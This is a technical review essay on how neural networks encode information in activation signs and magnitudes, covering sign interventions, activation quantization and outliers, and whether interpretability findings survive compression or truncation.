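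This is a fair defence of the second intervention alone, but it doesn't justify comparing it with the first, which has the problem the second was meant to avoid. Flipping signs leaves the magnitudes in that layer intact, but the next layer computes both signs and magnitudes from the damaged vector. The matching test would store the clean magnitudes and enforce them at every layer while letting the signs go wrong. Even that wouldn't separate signs from magnitudes for ReLU, because the magnitudes show which units are off.

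We can calculate how much the two kinds of damage differ in a single layer. We assume the activations are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and we measure damage by the cosine similarity between the original vector h and the damaged vector ĥ, h · ĥ / (‖h‖ ‖ĥ‖).

Flipping each sign with probability p keeps the vector's length but makes a share p of the terms hⱼ² in its dot product with the original negative. The cosine between the two vectors is therefore about 1 − 2p, or 0.6 for p = 0.2. Keeping the signs and randomising the magnitudes instead makes each term |hⱼ| |ηⱼ|. If hⱼ and ηⱼ are independent standard normal variables, their absolute values each average √(2/π), so the terms average 2/π and the cosine is about 0.64. Randomising every magnitude therefore lowers the cosine as much as flipping about 18% of the signs.

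The difference comes from how the damage spreads through the layers. In a wide layer with random weights and no biases, the cosine between two inputs carries over to the values entering φ, and an odd function such as tanh cannot raise it if it is positive. Flipping 20% of the signs in every layer therefore multiplies the cosine between the clean and altered activations by at most 0.6 per layer, leaving at most 0.6⁶, or about 0.05, after six layers. Random magnitudes would leave at most 0.07 if their effects could spread, but with the clean signs enforced in every layer, the cosine is 0.64 at any depth.

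Trained weights may correct errors or amplify them, so these numbers are only a guide. They show that a large difference in accuracy could arise even if a network were equally sensitive to signs and magnitudes in each layer. A better comparison would be to damage only one layer and let the rest of the network run freely in both cases.

### Most of a vector's direction is in its signs

The same calculation explains why binarisation does so little harm in general. Anderson and Berg (2017), in *The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks*, worked out the angle between a random vector and its signs. For d independent normal entries, the cosine is

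h · S / (‖h‖ ‖S‖) = Σⱼ |hⱼ| / (√d · ‖h‖).

The sum is close to d√(2/π) and the length ‖h‖ is close to √d, so the cosine approaches √(2/π), about 0.80, which is an angle of 37°. That is a small angle in a space with many dimensions, where two unrelated vectors are almost always close to 90° apart. With 1,024 dimensions, the cosine between unrelated vectors averages 0, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

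The cosine between a vector and its signs also varies less and less as d grows, with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√d. (Anderson and Berg give its variance as (1 − 1/π)/d, but a slip in the expansion makes this too large. The correct value is (1 − 3/π)/d, which gives a standard deviation of 0.007 for 1,024 dimensions.)

The next layer receives dot products of the activations with its weights. For normal activations, each sign is √(2/π) · hⱼ plus an error uncorrelated with hⱼ, so for any fixed weight vector w, w · S and w · h have a correlation of 0.80 over different inputs. If the vectors that matter point broadly along w, w · h is large compared with the errors, which partly cancel. Anderson and Berg found strong correlations of this kind in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, both when they binarised the weights and when they binarised the activations. But that network was trained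 with binary weights and activations from the start, which would have pushed it to tolerate them.

The first layer was an exception, with a much weaker correlation between the binary and continuous dot products. Its inputs are patches of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers, and three principal components account for 90% of their variance. The first two components are uniform patches of colour, which have a particular orientation relative to the axes, whereas the calculation assumes randomly oriented vectors. Anderson and Berg suggest keeping continuous weights in this layer, or rotating the vector, binarising it and rotating it back.

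Geometry also suggests a way to tell a network that computes with signs from one that uses the continuous vector. After flipping a set of units, the cosine is 1 minus twice the share of squared length that those units hold. The effect of a flip on the vector's direction therefore depends on the magnitude. For normal activations, the cosines are:

| Damage to one layer | Cosine with the original vector |
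|---|---|
| Flip the smallest 20% of entries | 0.99 |
| Keep the signs, use one magnitude for all | 0.80 |
| Keep the signs, use random magnitudes | 0.64 |
| Flip a random 20% of entries | 0.60 |
| Flip the largest 20% of entries | −0.30 |

If later layers depended only on which units are positive, flipping the signs of small entries would hurt accuracy as much as flipping the signs of large ones. If they used the vector as a whole, flipping small entries would have little effect. The random flips in the experiment above can't distinguish between these two possibilities. Another useful control would be to add ordinary noise until the cosine is 0.64, which would show whether keeping the correct signs works better than any other equally accurate approximation.

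### Votes that add up and deviations that cancel

Göring and colleagues offer a theory of why width makes the last layer's magnitudes dispensable. It uses the replacement introduced earlier, in which the magnitude Mⱼ gives way to μⱼ(s), its average over the images for which the unit's sign is s. Among all predictions based on the unit's sign alone, this average has the smallest mean squared error. The logit of class c is then the sum of a signs-only part and a remainder:

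f_c = [Σⱼ w_cj Sⱼ μⱼ(Sⱼ) + b_c] + Σⱼ w_cj Sⱼ [Mⱼ − μⱼ(Sⱼ)].

A margin splits in the same way, and each unit's term in the signs-only margin is like a vote for one of the two classes. If the votes favour the predicted class by m on average, then d units give a margin of dm. The terms in the remainder are deviations from an average, so some are positive and others negative. If they are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of σ, their sum has a standard deviation of σ√d. The ratio between the two parts is

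Z = dm / (σ√d) = (m/σ) √d.

For example, with m = 0.1 and σ = 1, a layer of 100 units has a signs-only margin of 10 and a remainder of typical size 10. With 10,000 units, the margin is 1,000 and the remainder's typical size is 100.

Their theorem turns this ratio into a bound on how often the signs-only network and the full network disagree. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the remainder is as large as the signs-only margin, without which they can't disagree, is at most 1/Z² for each rival class. Taking Z for the closest rival and adding up the C − 1 rivals gives

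share of disagreements ≤ (C − 1) × average of 1/Z².

With ten classes, a Z of 10 for every image guarantees at least 91% agreement, while a Z of 3 gives no guarantee. This part of the theorem holds even if the deviations are correlated. The growth with √d requires that the remainder's variance grow no faster than d.

In 360 plain SiLU networks trained on CIFAR-10, Z predicted disagreement well, whether a high value came from width or depth. In wide networks with enough layers, the two versions disagreed on fewer than 10% of images. This is the study's cleanest evidence that a network can compute with signs, because the test changes only one layer, uses the original readout and imposes no constraints, but it is not evidence about earlier layers. With a single hidden layer, Z stayed below 0.23 even with 4,096 units, because the votes hardly favoured any class.

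The predicted growth with width is harder to find in the measurements. These are the median values of Z on CIFAR-10:

| Width | SiLU, 6 layers | SiLU, 12 layers | tanh, 6 layers | tanh, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 256 | 5 | 9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1,024 | 7 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4,096 | 9 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

From the first row to the last, √d grows eightfold. Z roughly doubles in the six-layer SiLU networks, grows less in the deeper ones, and doesn't grow at all with tanh. So as networks get wider, m/σ must shrink or the deviations must become correlated. There is some sign of correlation on SVHN, where the average absolute correlation between units' deviations was at most 0.10 up to a width of 256 but reached about 0.6 in some wider networks. In those networks, most units were nearly always on or nearly always off.

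Göring and colleagues attribute the low values for tanh networks to the similar magnitudes of their positive and negative activations. In SiLU networks, positive activations are much larger on average than negative ones, which adds a constant to each signs-only margin. They argue that this constant can enlarge the margin. But the constant is the same for every image and changes sign when the two classes are swapped, so it raises the margin on images of one class and lowers it by the same amount on images of the other. It therefore can't explain why margins are larger for both classes.

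The theorem also doesn't explain the intervention results. It gives no useful guarantee for tanh networks or ResNets, the two that random magnitudes affected least. It works best for plain SiLU, GELU and ReLU networks, which lost more than 30 points when their magnitudes were randomized. The findings are compatible because the theorem replaces each magnitude with a typical value for its sign, while the intervention gives positive and negative activations the same random sizes. In a SiLU network, the signs may be almost sufficient if the typical size of each unit's positive and negative activations is also known.

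### Training a network to avoid shared signs

In a further experiment, Göring and colleagues changed the sign code during training. For each image, they took the inputs z to all the activation functions in the network and passed them through a steep curve, g = 1/(1 + e^(−z/τ)) with τ = 0.005, which is close to 1 for units that are on and close to 0 for the rest. They scaled g to length 1 and added a penalty to the usual training loss:

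λ × average of (gᵢ · gₖ)² over pairs of images i and k from the same class.

The penalty is smallest when images of the same class have no active units in common. Its weight λ rose slowly to 500 during training.

With eight layers of 1,024 SiLU units, the network still learned 97% of its SVHN training images, but its test accuracy fell to about 40%, roughly half that of a normally trained network of the same size. The sign codes had lost most of their class structure, and only 34% of an image's five nearest training images by sign code shared its label. Networks with ReLU and GELU behaved similarly, while tanh networks, which needed a sign-based version of the penalty, were affected less. Across normally trained networks of different sizes, the share of same-label neighbours had a rank correlation of 0.83 with test accuracy.

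The penalty changes too much to support Göring and colleagues' conclusion that a network needs similar signs within a class to do well on new images. In a ReLU network, two images with no active units in common have activation vectors at right angles, whatever the magnitudes. Forcing images of the same class apart in this way therefore destroys the similarity of the whole vectors, and a network whose layers represent every cat as unrelated to every other cat will do badly on new cats. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may affect other properties that go along with the signs.

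One comparison in the paper suggests that shared active units matter more than agreement in sign. Penalising sign agreement instead of shared active units in SiLU, GELU and ReLU networks either made training unstable or left the network with some ability to generalise. Two images can agree on only half of their signs, no more than chance, and still have a quarter of all units active in both. Those shared units have large activations and are apparently enough to help the network generalise.

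### Language models

All these classifiers work on small images, and Göring and colleagues leave larger tasks and language models to future work. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports related tests on language models. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang replaced every entry of the final residual-stream vector with +1 or −1, fed the result to the model's unembedding matrix, and compared the predicted next token with the intact model's on 200 prompts. They also tried keeping only the signs of the 800 entries with the largest magnitudes.

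| Model | Same top token, all signs | Original top token among the first five, all signs | Same top token, 800 signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 52% | 80% | 64% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 42% | 67% | 48.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 93.5% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.5% | 55.5% | 50.5% |

Shuffling the signs among the dimensions reduced agreement on the top token to zero, so the signs hold a lot of information about it. But even with the signs left in place, the models' top token changed on 35% to 63% of prompts, far more often than the wide image classifiers' top class did. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens or more, and many may have nearly equal logits.

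The last column is evidence against a purely binary code. Discarding the signs of the smaller entries, more than two thirds of the total, improved agreement in all four models. Choosing which signs to discard requires the magnitudes. This improvement is expected from geometry in the two smaller models, which have 2,560 dimensions. If the entries are normally distributed, the signs of the 800 largest by magnitude have a cosine of 0.86 with the original vector, compared with 0.80 for all the signs.

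In another experiment, Nalagatla and colleagues avoided the problem of enforcing signs at every layer by intervening in only one. They corrupted the subject of a factual prompt, which made the correct answer less likely, and then restored the clean signs at the subject's position in that layer. The magnitudes stayed corrupted, and the later layers ran without intervention. At 5% of the model's depth, this recovered 93% to 100% of the lost probability in eight models, two of which aren't transformers. At half the depth, it recovered 54% to 97%, and at three quarters, no more than 47%, because the information had by then moved to other positions. Using random signs instead made the answer even less likely than the corruption had.

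A language model can continue from activations with correct signs and wrong magnitudes. It is less clear whether signs are special, because restoring them also restores most of the vector's direction. If the entries are symmetric around zero, clean signs with unrelated magnitudes have a cosine of about 0.64 with the clean vector, while clean magnitudes with unrelated signs have a cosine near zero. A noisy copy of the clean vector might therefore work just as well as the correct signs.

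The effect of flipping signs depended heavily on which signs were flipped and where. For concepts such as animals or colours, Nalagatla and colleagues found the dimensions whose signs best separate the concept's words from the rest of the vocabulary. Reversing those signs lowered the logits of the concept's words by 5 to 24 in 18 of 20 cases, while reversing the signs of the same number of random dimensions lowered them by about 4 at most. However, the chosen dimensions tend to have large magnitudes, so reversing them moves the vector further. A stricter control would reverse random dimensions with the same total squared magnitude.

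In the 64-layer Qwen3-32B, these flips changed the logits when made after layer 60 but not when made after layer 48, although the signs identified the concept equally well at both depths. Nalagatla and colleagues attribute this to the layers in between, which rebuild the damaged signs from the earlier text. The image classifiers could not recover this way because every layer received new flips. After layer 48, the signs at the edited position contained the concept, but the model's output did not depend on them.

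## How few bits per activation can a network tolerate?

Language models can run on 4-bit activations with little loss, but usually only if engineers first rotate the axes or handle a few enormous activations separately. Without these steps, some transformers fail even at 8 bits. Rounding uses one grid for all the entries of a vector, so a single large entry can make the grid too coarse for the others.

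### The error from rounding

Suppose the levels are a step s apart and the activations spread over many steps. The rounding error e of an activation is then equally likely to lie anywhere between −s/2 and s/2, and its mean square is

(1/s) ∫ e² de = s²/12,

with the integral running from −s/2 to s/2. Removing one bit halves the number of levels. Over the same range the step doubles, so the mean squared error quadruples. On a signed grid that avoids clamping, the step is the largest absolute value divided by 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1, which makes the last few bits more expensive. Going from 8 bits to 7 multiplies the error by 4.06, and going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies it by 5.4.

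The error is still small if the activations are normally distributed. Among 4,096 standard normal values, the largest absolute value is typically about 3.8, so the 4-bit step is 3.8/7 = 0.54 and the mean squared error is 2.5% of the variance. The rounded vector has a cosine of about 0.99 with the original, compared with 0.80 when only the signs are kept.

This also shows why rounding can work better than truncation when storage is limited. Suppose all directions have equal variance and each activation uses 8 bits. Halving the storage by dropping half the components loses 50% of the variance, while halving it by rounding to 4 bits loses 2.5%. Salfati reports that rounding also did better in the key-value cache, where a language model stores vectors from earlier tokens for its attention heads. At equal storage, perplexity in five models was 4 to 364 points lower with rounding than with truncation.

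### One large entry can erase the rest

Now let one of the 4,096 entries be 60 and all the others about 0.5 in size. The 4-bit step is 60/7, or about 8.6, and everything below 4.3 rounds to zero. The large entry survives exactly and the other 4,095 vanish. (The formula s²/12 no longer applies, because these entries don't spread over many steps.)

The vector rounded to 4 bits still has a cosine of 0.88 with the original, because the large entry contributes most of the squared length. Binarisation would give a cosine of only 0.48, but it would preserve the sign of every entry. If the 60 is the same for every input, the 4-bit vector contains no information about the input, while the binarised vector still does. Using 8 bits barely helps, because the step is then 0.47 and every entry between 0.24 and 0.71 becomes 0.47.

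A rotation can remove the problem. A Hadamard matrix is an orthogonal matrix whose entries all have the same absolute size, and one can build it by repeated doubling:

H₁ = (1), H₂ₙ = (1/√2) · [Hₙ, Hₙ; Hₙ, −Hₙ].

With 4,096 coordinates, every entry of the rotation matrix is 1/64 or −1/64, so the large activation adds or subtracts 60/64, about 0.94, in each coordinate. If the other activations have random signs, their contributions are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. The largest coordinate is then about 2.7, the 4-bit step is 0.39, and the typical rounding error is the step divided by √12, or 0.11. Rotating back leaves the total error unchanged, so the activations of size 0.5 are recovered with errors of about 0.11.

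If all 4,096 coordinates equal 0.94, the same matrix does the opposite and gathers them into a single entry of 60. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) flips a random selection of signs before applying the matrix, which makes such concentration very unlikely. In the residual stream, the rotation adds no computation at run time because it can be merged into the neighbouring weights. Inside the attention and feed-forward blocks, the model has to compute some of the rotations as it runs.

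The original and rotated models compute the same function before rounding, so if only one still works after 4-bit rounding, the difference comes from how the information is distributed across the axes. A failed rounding test is therefore weak evidence that the computation needs more precision, whereas a successful test shows that the tested number of bits per coordinate is enough in at least one set of axes.

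### A few dimensions that rounding can't handle

Real transformers resemble the example with the 60. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) rounded both weights and activations to 8 bits, using a separate step size for each token's activations. The perplexity of a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 12.45 to 16.48, worse than that of a rounded model half its size.

Dettmers and colleagues traced the failure to *outlier features*, dimensions in which activations have a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of tokens. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a 2,048-token text produced about 150,000 of these large values, all in six dimensions. When they kept the outlier dimensions in 16 bits and rounded the other 99.9% of values to 8 bits, the larger model's perplexity returned to 12.45.

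The model also depends on the outlier dimensions. Zeroing at most seven of them raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while zeroing seven random dimensions raised it by 0.1%. But the random dimensions are a weak control, because zeroing them changes the vector much less.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a second kind of large value. A *massive activation* is a single number at one token, above 100 and roughly 1,000 or more times the median size, whereas an outlier feature is a dimension that is large at many tokens. In LLaMA2-7B the largest massive activation was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. A text had at most four, always in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Massive activations make up the huge vectors that distorted the explained variance in PCA. In the two models Sun and colleagues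 checked, none of the dimensions with massive activations was an outlier feature.

They then changed only these few numbers, in the layer where they first appear, and ran the rest of the model. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the experiment on many more models. The first two rows below come from Sun and colleagues and the others from Owen and colleagues.

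| Model | Perplexity | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Models vary enormously in how much they depend on massive activations, and Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict this. Replacing these activations with their mean over other texts is almost always harmless, so they carry almost no information about the current text. They act as a constant that later computation depends on, like the bias b in a layer.

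Variance is badly misleading here. In LLaMA2-7B the largest massive activation averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so its variance is about 20,000. If the other 4,095 entries of that token have standard deviations of about 0.5, their variances add up to only about 1,000. Yet removing the variation in the massive activations left perplexity unchanged. Normalisation explains most of this. It divides the vector by its length, so when a few entries dominate the length, scaling them together changes almost nothing in the result. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that in LLaMA-2-7B, the variance of a normalised entry across texts was about 0.0001 for the token with the massive activations and about 1 for ordinary tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes similar near-constant vectors in Llama and Qwen models.

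It is less clear why the large values line up with single dimensions, since a rotated model would compute the same function. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) supports the view that this alignment comes from the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights in training, rather than from the architecture. This is plausible because common optimisers such as Adam scale the update of each weight separately, so training can favour particular axes even when the finished function doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

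### Why image classifiers seemed not to need magnitudes

A magnitude can matter because it varies with the input or because later layers rely on its usual size. Setting a massive activation to its mean removes only the variation and doesn't harm the model, while setting it to zero also removes the usual size. This difference may explain why these models collapsed but the ResNet image classifiers of Göring and colleagues stayed accurate after noise replaced every magnitude.

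The theory behind the sign-code experiments replaces each activation's magnitude with the unit's average magnitude for that sign. Doing this to massive activations has almost no effect on the network's performance. Using random magnitudes from a standard normal distribution instead would probably ruin LLaMA2-7B's performance, because it would replace a magnitude near 2,557 with one that averages 0.8. That failure would not show that the exact magnitude carries information about the text.

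Some image classifiers don't tolerate coarse activations either. Chen and colleagues rounded the weights and activations of DINOv2 vision transformers to 8 bits, using one step size for the activations in each layer. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of the ViT-B version fell from 84.7% to 6.0%. It recovered to 74.1% when they replaced the tokens carrying massive activations with fixed vectors. The larger ViT-L version fell only from 86.2% to 84.5% with rounding alone, so size alone doesn't predict how much accuracy a model loses.

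### Rounding a finished language model to 4 bits

The best comparison of remedies uses LLaMA-2-7B with 4 bits each for the weights, activations and key-value cache. Ashkboos and colleagues computed a new activation step size for each token, while Chen and colleagues fixed one per layer in advance.

| Treatment | Activation step | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No rounding | – | 5.47 |
| Plain rounding | per layer | 5,860 |
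| Rotation | per layer | 425 |
| Rotation | per token | 8.37 |
| Rotation, better weight rounding | per token | 6.10 |
| Rotation, massive activations replaced | per layer | 6.31 |

The gap between 425 and 8.37 probably comes mainly from how the quantization step is set. A rotation doesn't shorten a vector, so if all tokens share a step, one token with a very long vector still makes the step larger for all the others. RMSNorm evens out the lengths before most matrix multiplications, but not before the last one in a feed-forward block.

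Chen and colleagues solve this by setting the huge token's vector to zero before that multiplication. In the following layers, they insert precomputed averages of its *key* and *value*, the two vectors through which other tokens attend to it. In the unrounded model, this substitution raises perplexity only from 5.47 to 5.48. The values that made plain rounding fail were therefore nearly constant, and the model does not need to compute them.

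Part of the remaining damage comes from rounding the weights rather than the activations. Rotation with a separate step size for each token adds 2.90 to the perplexity, but 2.27 of that disappears when Ashkboos and colleagues switch to a weight-rounding method that compensates for its own errors. At 8 bits, even plain weight rounding gives a perplexity of 5.50.

Task accuracy can drop noticeably even when perplexity rises only slightly. With the better weight rounding, average accuracy on six language tasks fell from 69.8% to 65.6%. It fell less in the 70-billion-parameter version, from 77.1% to 76.0%.

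### Training a network to use coarse activations

Engineers can also build the rounding into training. In *Quantized Neural Networks* (2016), Hubara, Courbariaux and colleagues trained networks in which every weight and every hidden activation was +1 or −1. Ordinary training can't do this because the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so the earlier layers get no information about how to improve. The *straight-through estimator* solves this by keeping the sign function when the network computes an answer, but replacing its slope when training works backwards through the layers. The replacement slope is 1 for inputs between −1 and 1, and 0 elsewhere. The small updates accumulate in full-precision copies of the weights.

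On CIFAR-10 the binary network made 10.2% errors, about as many as a comparable ordinary network. Accuracy dropped more on ImageNet, where the convolutional network AlexNet reached 41.8% with binary weights and activations, compared with 56.6% normally. Using two bits per activation, with the weights still binary, raised this to 51.0%. GoogLeNet's accuracy fell from 71.6% to 47.1% with one-bit weights and activations, and to 66.5% with four-bit ones. A small recurrent language model's perplexity rose from 97 to 100 with four bits.

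Four-bit activations now work in much larger language models. In *BitNet v2*, Wang, Ma and Wei (2025) trained models whose weights take only three values, first with 8-bit activations on 95 billion tokens and then with 4-bit activations on another 5 billion. Both versions have equally coarse weights, so comparing them mostly tests the effect of coarser activations.

| Parameters | Perplexity, 8-bit | Perplexity, 4-bit | Accuracy, 8-bit | Accuracy, 4-bit |
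|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 13.50 | 13.78 | 44.3% | 44.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.14 | 11.33 | 51.2% | 50.4% |
| 3 billion | 9.72 | 9.85 | 55.7% | 55.4% |
| 7 billion | 9.14 | 9.24 | 58.7% | 58.3% |

Even during training, 4-bit activations required a Hadamard rotation before two of the layers in each block. Without it, training diverged, although the models trained normally with 8-bit activations. Storing keys and values in 3 bits and queries in 4 lowered the accuracy of the 8-bit version of the largest model by another 0.6 percentage points. This setup kept the first token's keys and values at 8 bits.

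Wang and colleagues' 4-bit rule also differs from the one in the outlier example because it sets the step from the mean absolute value instead of the maximum and clamps values beyond the grid. For 4,096 normally distributed activations, this clamps about 2.5% of them but nearly halves the total squared error, because the step is much smaller.

Training a model with low-precision activations worked better than rounding the activations of a finished model. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model with three-valued weights, two rotation methods applied after training gave perplexities of 20.8 and 19.8, compared with 11.3 for the model trained with 4-bit activations. Much of the difference came from rotating weights that training had fitted to three values. When Wang and colleagues left most of those weights unrotated, the perplexity of both methods fell to 13.5.

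Some recent projects use 4-bit numbers for nearly all of training, including the gradients. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, a format in which each block of 16 numbers has its own scale. Its loss was close to that of a model trained in 8 bits, and its accuracy was comparable on most tasks. The accuracy tests ran in 16 bits, so they show that 4-bit training works but don't show whether the finished model tolerates 4-bit activations. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares training methods on models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, and concludes that some layers must stay in higher precision to recover full accuracy.

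These results show that a network can learn to work with coarse activations, but not how much precision an ordinary network uses, because training can put the information into a form that survives rounding.

### Do neurons and features survive?

A rounded model may give the same answers while its internal activations change. This matters to researchers who study a full-precision model but want their findings to hold for the compressed version people use. The studies here mostly round the weights, which changes the activations indirectly.

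Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, compared 16-bit models with versions rounded to 8 and 4 bits. The 8-bit version uses the method of Dettmers and colleagues, which rounds both weights and activations, while the 4-bit version rounds only weights. Singh and Sajjad counted dead neurons, which are neurons whose activations stay at zero, or within 0.1 of zero for smooth activation functions, on every input in a dataset. Rounding hardly changed the share of dead neurons, which in the first layer of OPT-6.7B was 23.35% at 16 bits, 23.45% at 8 and 23.43% at 4.

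They also counted the units that contributed most to the answers on a set of yes-or-no questions, using a method that assigns each unit a share of the output. From 16 bits to 4 bits, the count rose from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2 but fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B, so rounding had no consistent effect on this measure. Even a stable count wouldn't prove much, since different units could be contributing.

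Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, compared individual features before and after rounding. Duan applied a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Gemma-2-2B, unchanged, to the activations of both the original and the rounded model on the same 500,000 tokens. A feature counts as surviving if its activations in the two models correlate above 0.9, as degraded if the correlation is between 0.5 and 0.9, and as damaged if it is below 0.5.

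| Bits per weight | Perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 46.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 46.8 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | 43.4 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | 44.8 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |

At 6 bits, perplexity is slightly better than in the original model, although almost half the features have changed noticeably. At 4 bits, only 12.4% of the features survive and 54.7% are damaged.

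Duan's perplexity of 46.4 for the unrounded Gemma-2-2B is nearly six times the 8.05 that Owen and colleagues measured on text from the same Wikipedia-based collection. One possible cause is a missing opening token, since Owen and colleagues also found that Gemma models can depend heavily on the special token that normally opens a text. The apparent improvement from rounding may therefore be a by-product of running the model under unusual conditions.

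The share of features that survive rounding also depends on the correlation threshold. In Pythia-70M, the other model Duan tested, 62% of features survived 6-bit rounding with a threshold of 0.9, but 80% would survive with a threshold of 0.8 and 44% with one of 0.95. If rounding adds independent noise to a feature, a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to noise with 23% of the feature's variance.

Which features survived fits the noise explanation. At 6 bits, 5% of the quarter of Gemma's features with the lowest peak activations survived, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest. Removing small weights instead of rounding them damaged largely the same features. Weak features are easily lost in noise from any source, so a researcher who relies on one should check it again in the compressed model.

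The frozen autoencoder is like an original readout because it was fitted to the undamaged activations. A new autoencoder trained on the damaged activations might recover many of the features that the frozen one misses.

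## Does a truncated network still match the original on unfamiliar inputs?

A truncated network often doesn't match the original on unfamiliar inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2024) simplified small transformers that match brackets or complete computer code. The simplified versions gave nearly the same answers as the originals on some test sets and clearly different answers on others. Part of their main result seems to come from the inputs being longer rather than unfamiliar, but experiments on larger language models confirm that a truncation can depend heavily on the text used to fit it.

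### A language made of brackets

In the main experiment, a sentence is a string of correctly nested brackets, such as ([]){}. There are 20 types of bracket. The *depth* at any point is the number of brackets still open, and it never exceeds 10. A closing bracket must have the same type as the most recent bracket still open, so a model that finds that bracket can predict the closing one with certainty. Friedman and colleagues scored only closing brackets at least 10 positions after their partners.

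They trained a transformer with two layers, each with one attention head, on 200,000 sentences, and repeated the training from three random starts. The test sets differ in depth and in *structure*, the pattern of opening and closing brackets regardless of type. For example, ([]) and {()} have the same structure. Each of the four test sets contains 20,000 sentences:

- new sentences with structures that occur in the training data
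- sentences of up to 32 tokens with unseen structures
- longer sentences with unseen structures
- sentences that reach a depth of at least 10, from a version of the language that allows 20.

The original model was perfect on seen structures, nearly perfect on unseen ones and about 75% accurate on the deep sentences.

### Simplifying one attention head

An attention head computes a *query* vector for the current position and a *key* vector for each token so far. The dot product of the query with each token's key is that token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The weights determine how much the head takes from each token. In this model, the first layer seems to work out the depth at each position, and the second uses the depth to find the most recent open bracket.

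Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's head in three ways and left the rest of the model unchanged:

1. **Truncation.** They computed the top singular vectors of the keys and queries from 1,000 training sentences. (These are the directions that PCA gives if one doesn't subtract the mean.) If the columns of U are the directions kept, the score of a key k for a query q changes from q · k to (Uᵀq) · (Uᵀk).
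2. **Clustering.** They sorted the keys and the queries into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of the nearest cluster.
3. **One-hot attention.** They gave all the weight to the token with the highest score. This method needs no data for fitting.

They then counted how often the simplified and original models made the same prediction and measured how much the two models' attention patterns differed.

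| Test set | Original model | Truncated or clustered | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | perfect | close agreement | close agreement |
| Unseen structures | nearly perfect | clearly lower agreement | close agreement |
| Greater depth | about 75% correct | clearly lower agreement | lower agreement, slightly more accurate |

A network truncated to four of the 32 dimensions matched the original's answers nearly 100% of the time on seen structures, but it often gave a different answer on unseen structures, even though the original was almost always right.

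When the simplified heads made errors on the shorter unseen structures, they usually attended to a bracket too early in the sentence, an even number of positions away from the correct one. The keys and queries prominently encode whether the depth is odd or even. The simplified heads apparently kept this feature but lost some of the finer differences between depths.

One-hot attention made the opposite kind of error on deep sentences, where it made the simplified model slightly better at the task than the original. The original head sometimes gave the right bracket the highest score but spread too much weight over the other tokens. Suppose the right bracket scores 3 higher than every other token. Softmax then gives it about 20 times the weight of any other token, which is 80% of the total with five competitors but only 33% with 40. One-hot attention gives it 100% in both cases. Someone who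 studied only the simplified model would therefore expect the original to perform better on deep sentences than it does.

### Were the sentences unfamiliar or only longer?

The comparison between seen and unseen structures is weaker evidence about unfamiliar inputs than it appears. Five pairs of brackets can form 42 structures, and 15 pairs can form about 9.7 million if we ignore the limit on depth. Long structures therefore almost never repeat, and the longest sentence in the seen-structure set has only 30 tokens.

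Friedman and colleagues also drew new sentences the same way as the training set, leaving out only exact repeats. Almost all of these had unseen structures, and the results on them were nearly identical to those on the long unseen structures. This means the test set of long, unseen structures is typical of the training data and the one with short, repeated structures is unusual, so four dimensions were probably never enough for a typical sentence.

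The depth test does involve a real change in the inputs. With eight dimensions kept, the truncated model made much the same errors as the original at shallower depths, but it did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded. A model trained from another random start showed a similar pattern.

### Completing code in unseen languages

In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues trained larger transformers, with four layers and four attention heads per layer, to predict the next character in Java functions whose brackets were nested at most three deep. They truncated the 64-dimensional keys and queries of one head at a time. They compared the truncated and original models only on characters the original had predicted correctly, so every disagreement was a mistake introduced by the truncation.

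Truncated networks matched the originals more closely on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. The difference was statistically significant at every level of truncation, although the test compared only three training runs. The gap between Java and the other languages was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java's reserved words. A model can often predict a space from the characters just before it, but to copy a name it must find the right place in the earlier text.

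One head caused much of the disagreement on repeated names. With 16 dimensions kept, agreement on the characters in these names fell to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the unseen languages. The head appears to be part of an *induction head*, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next.

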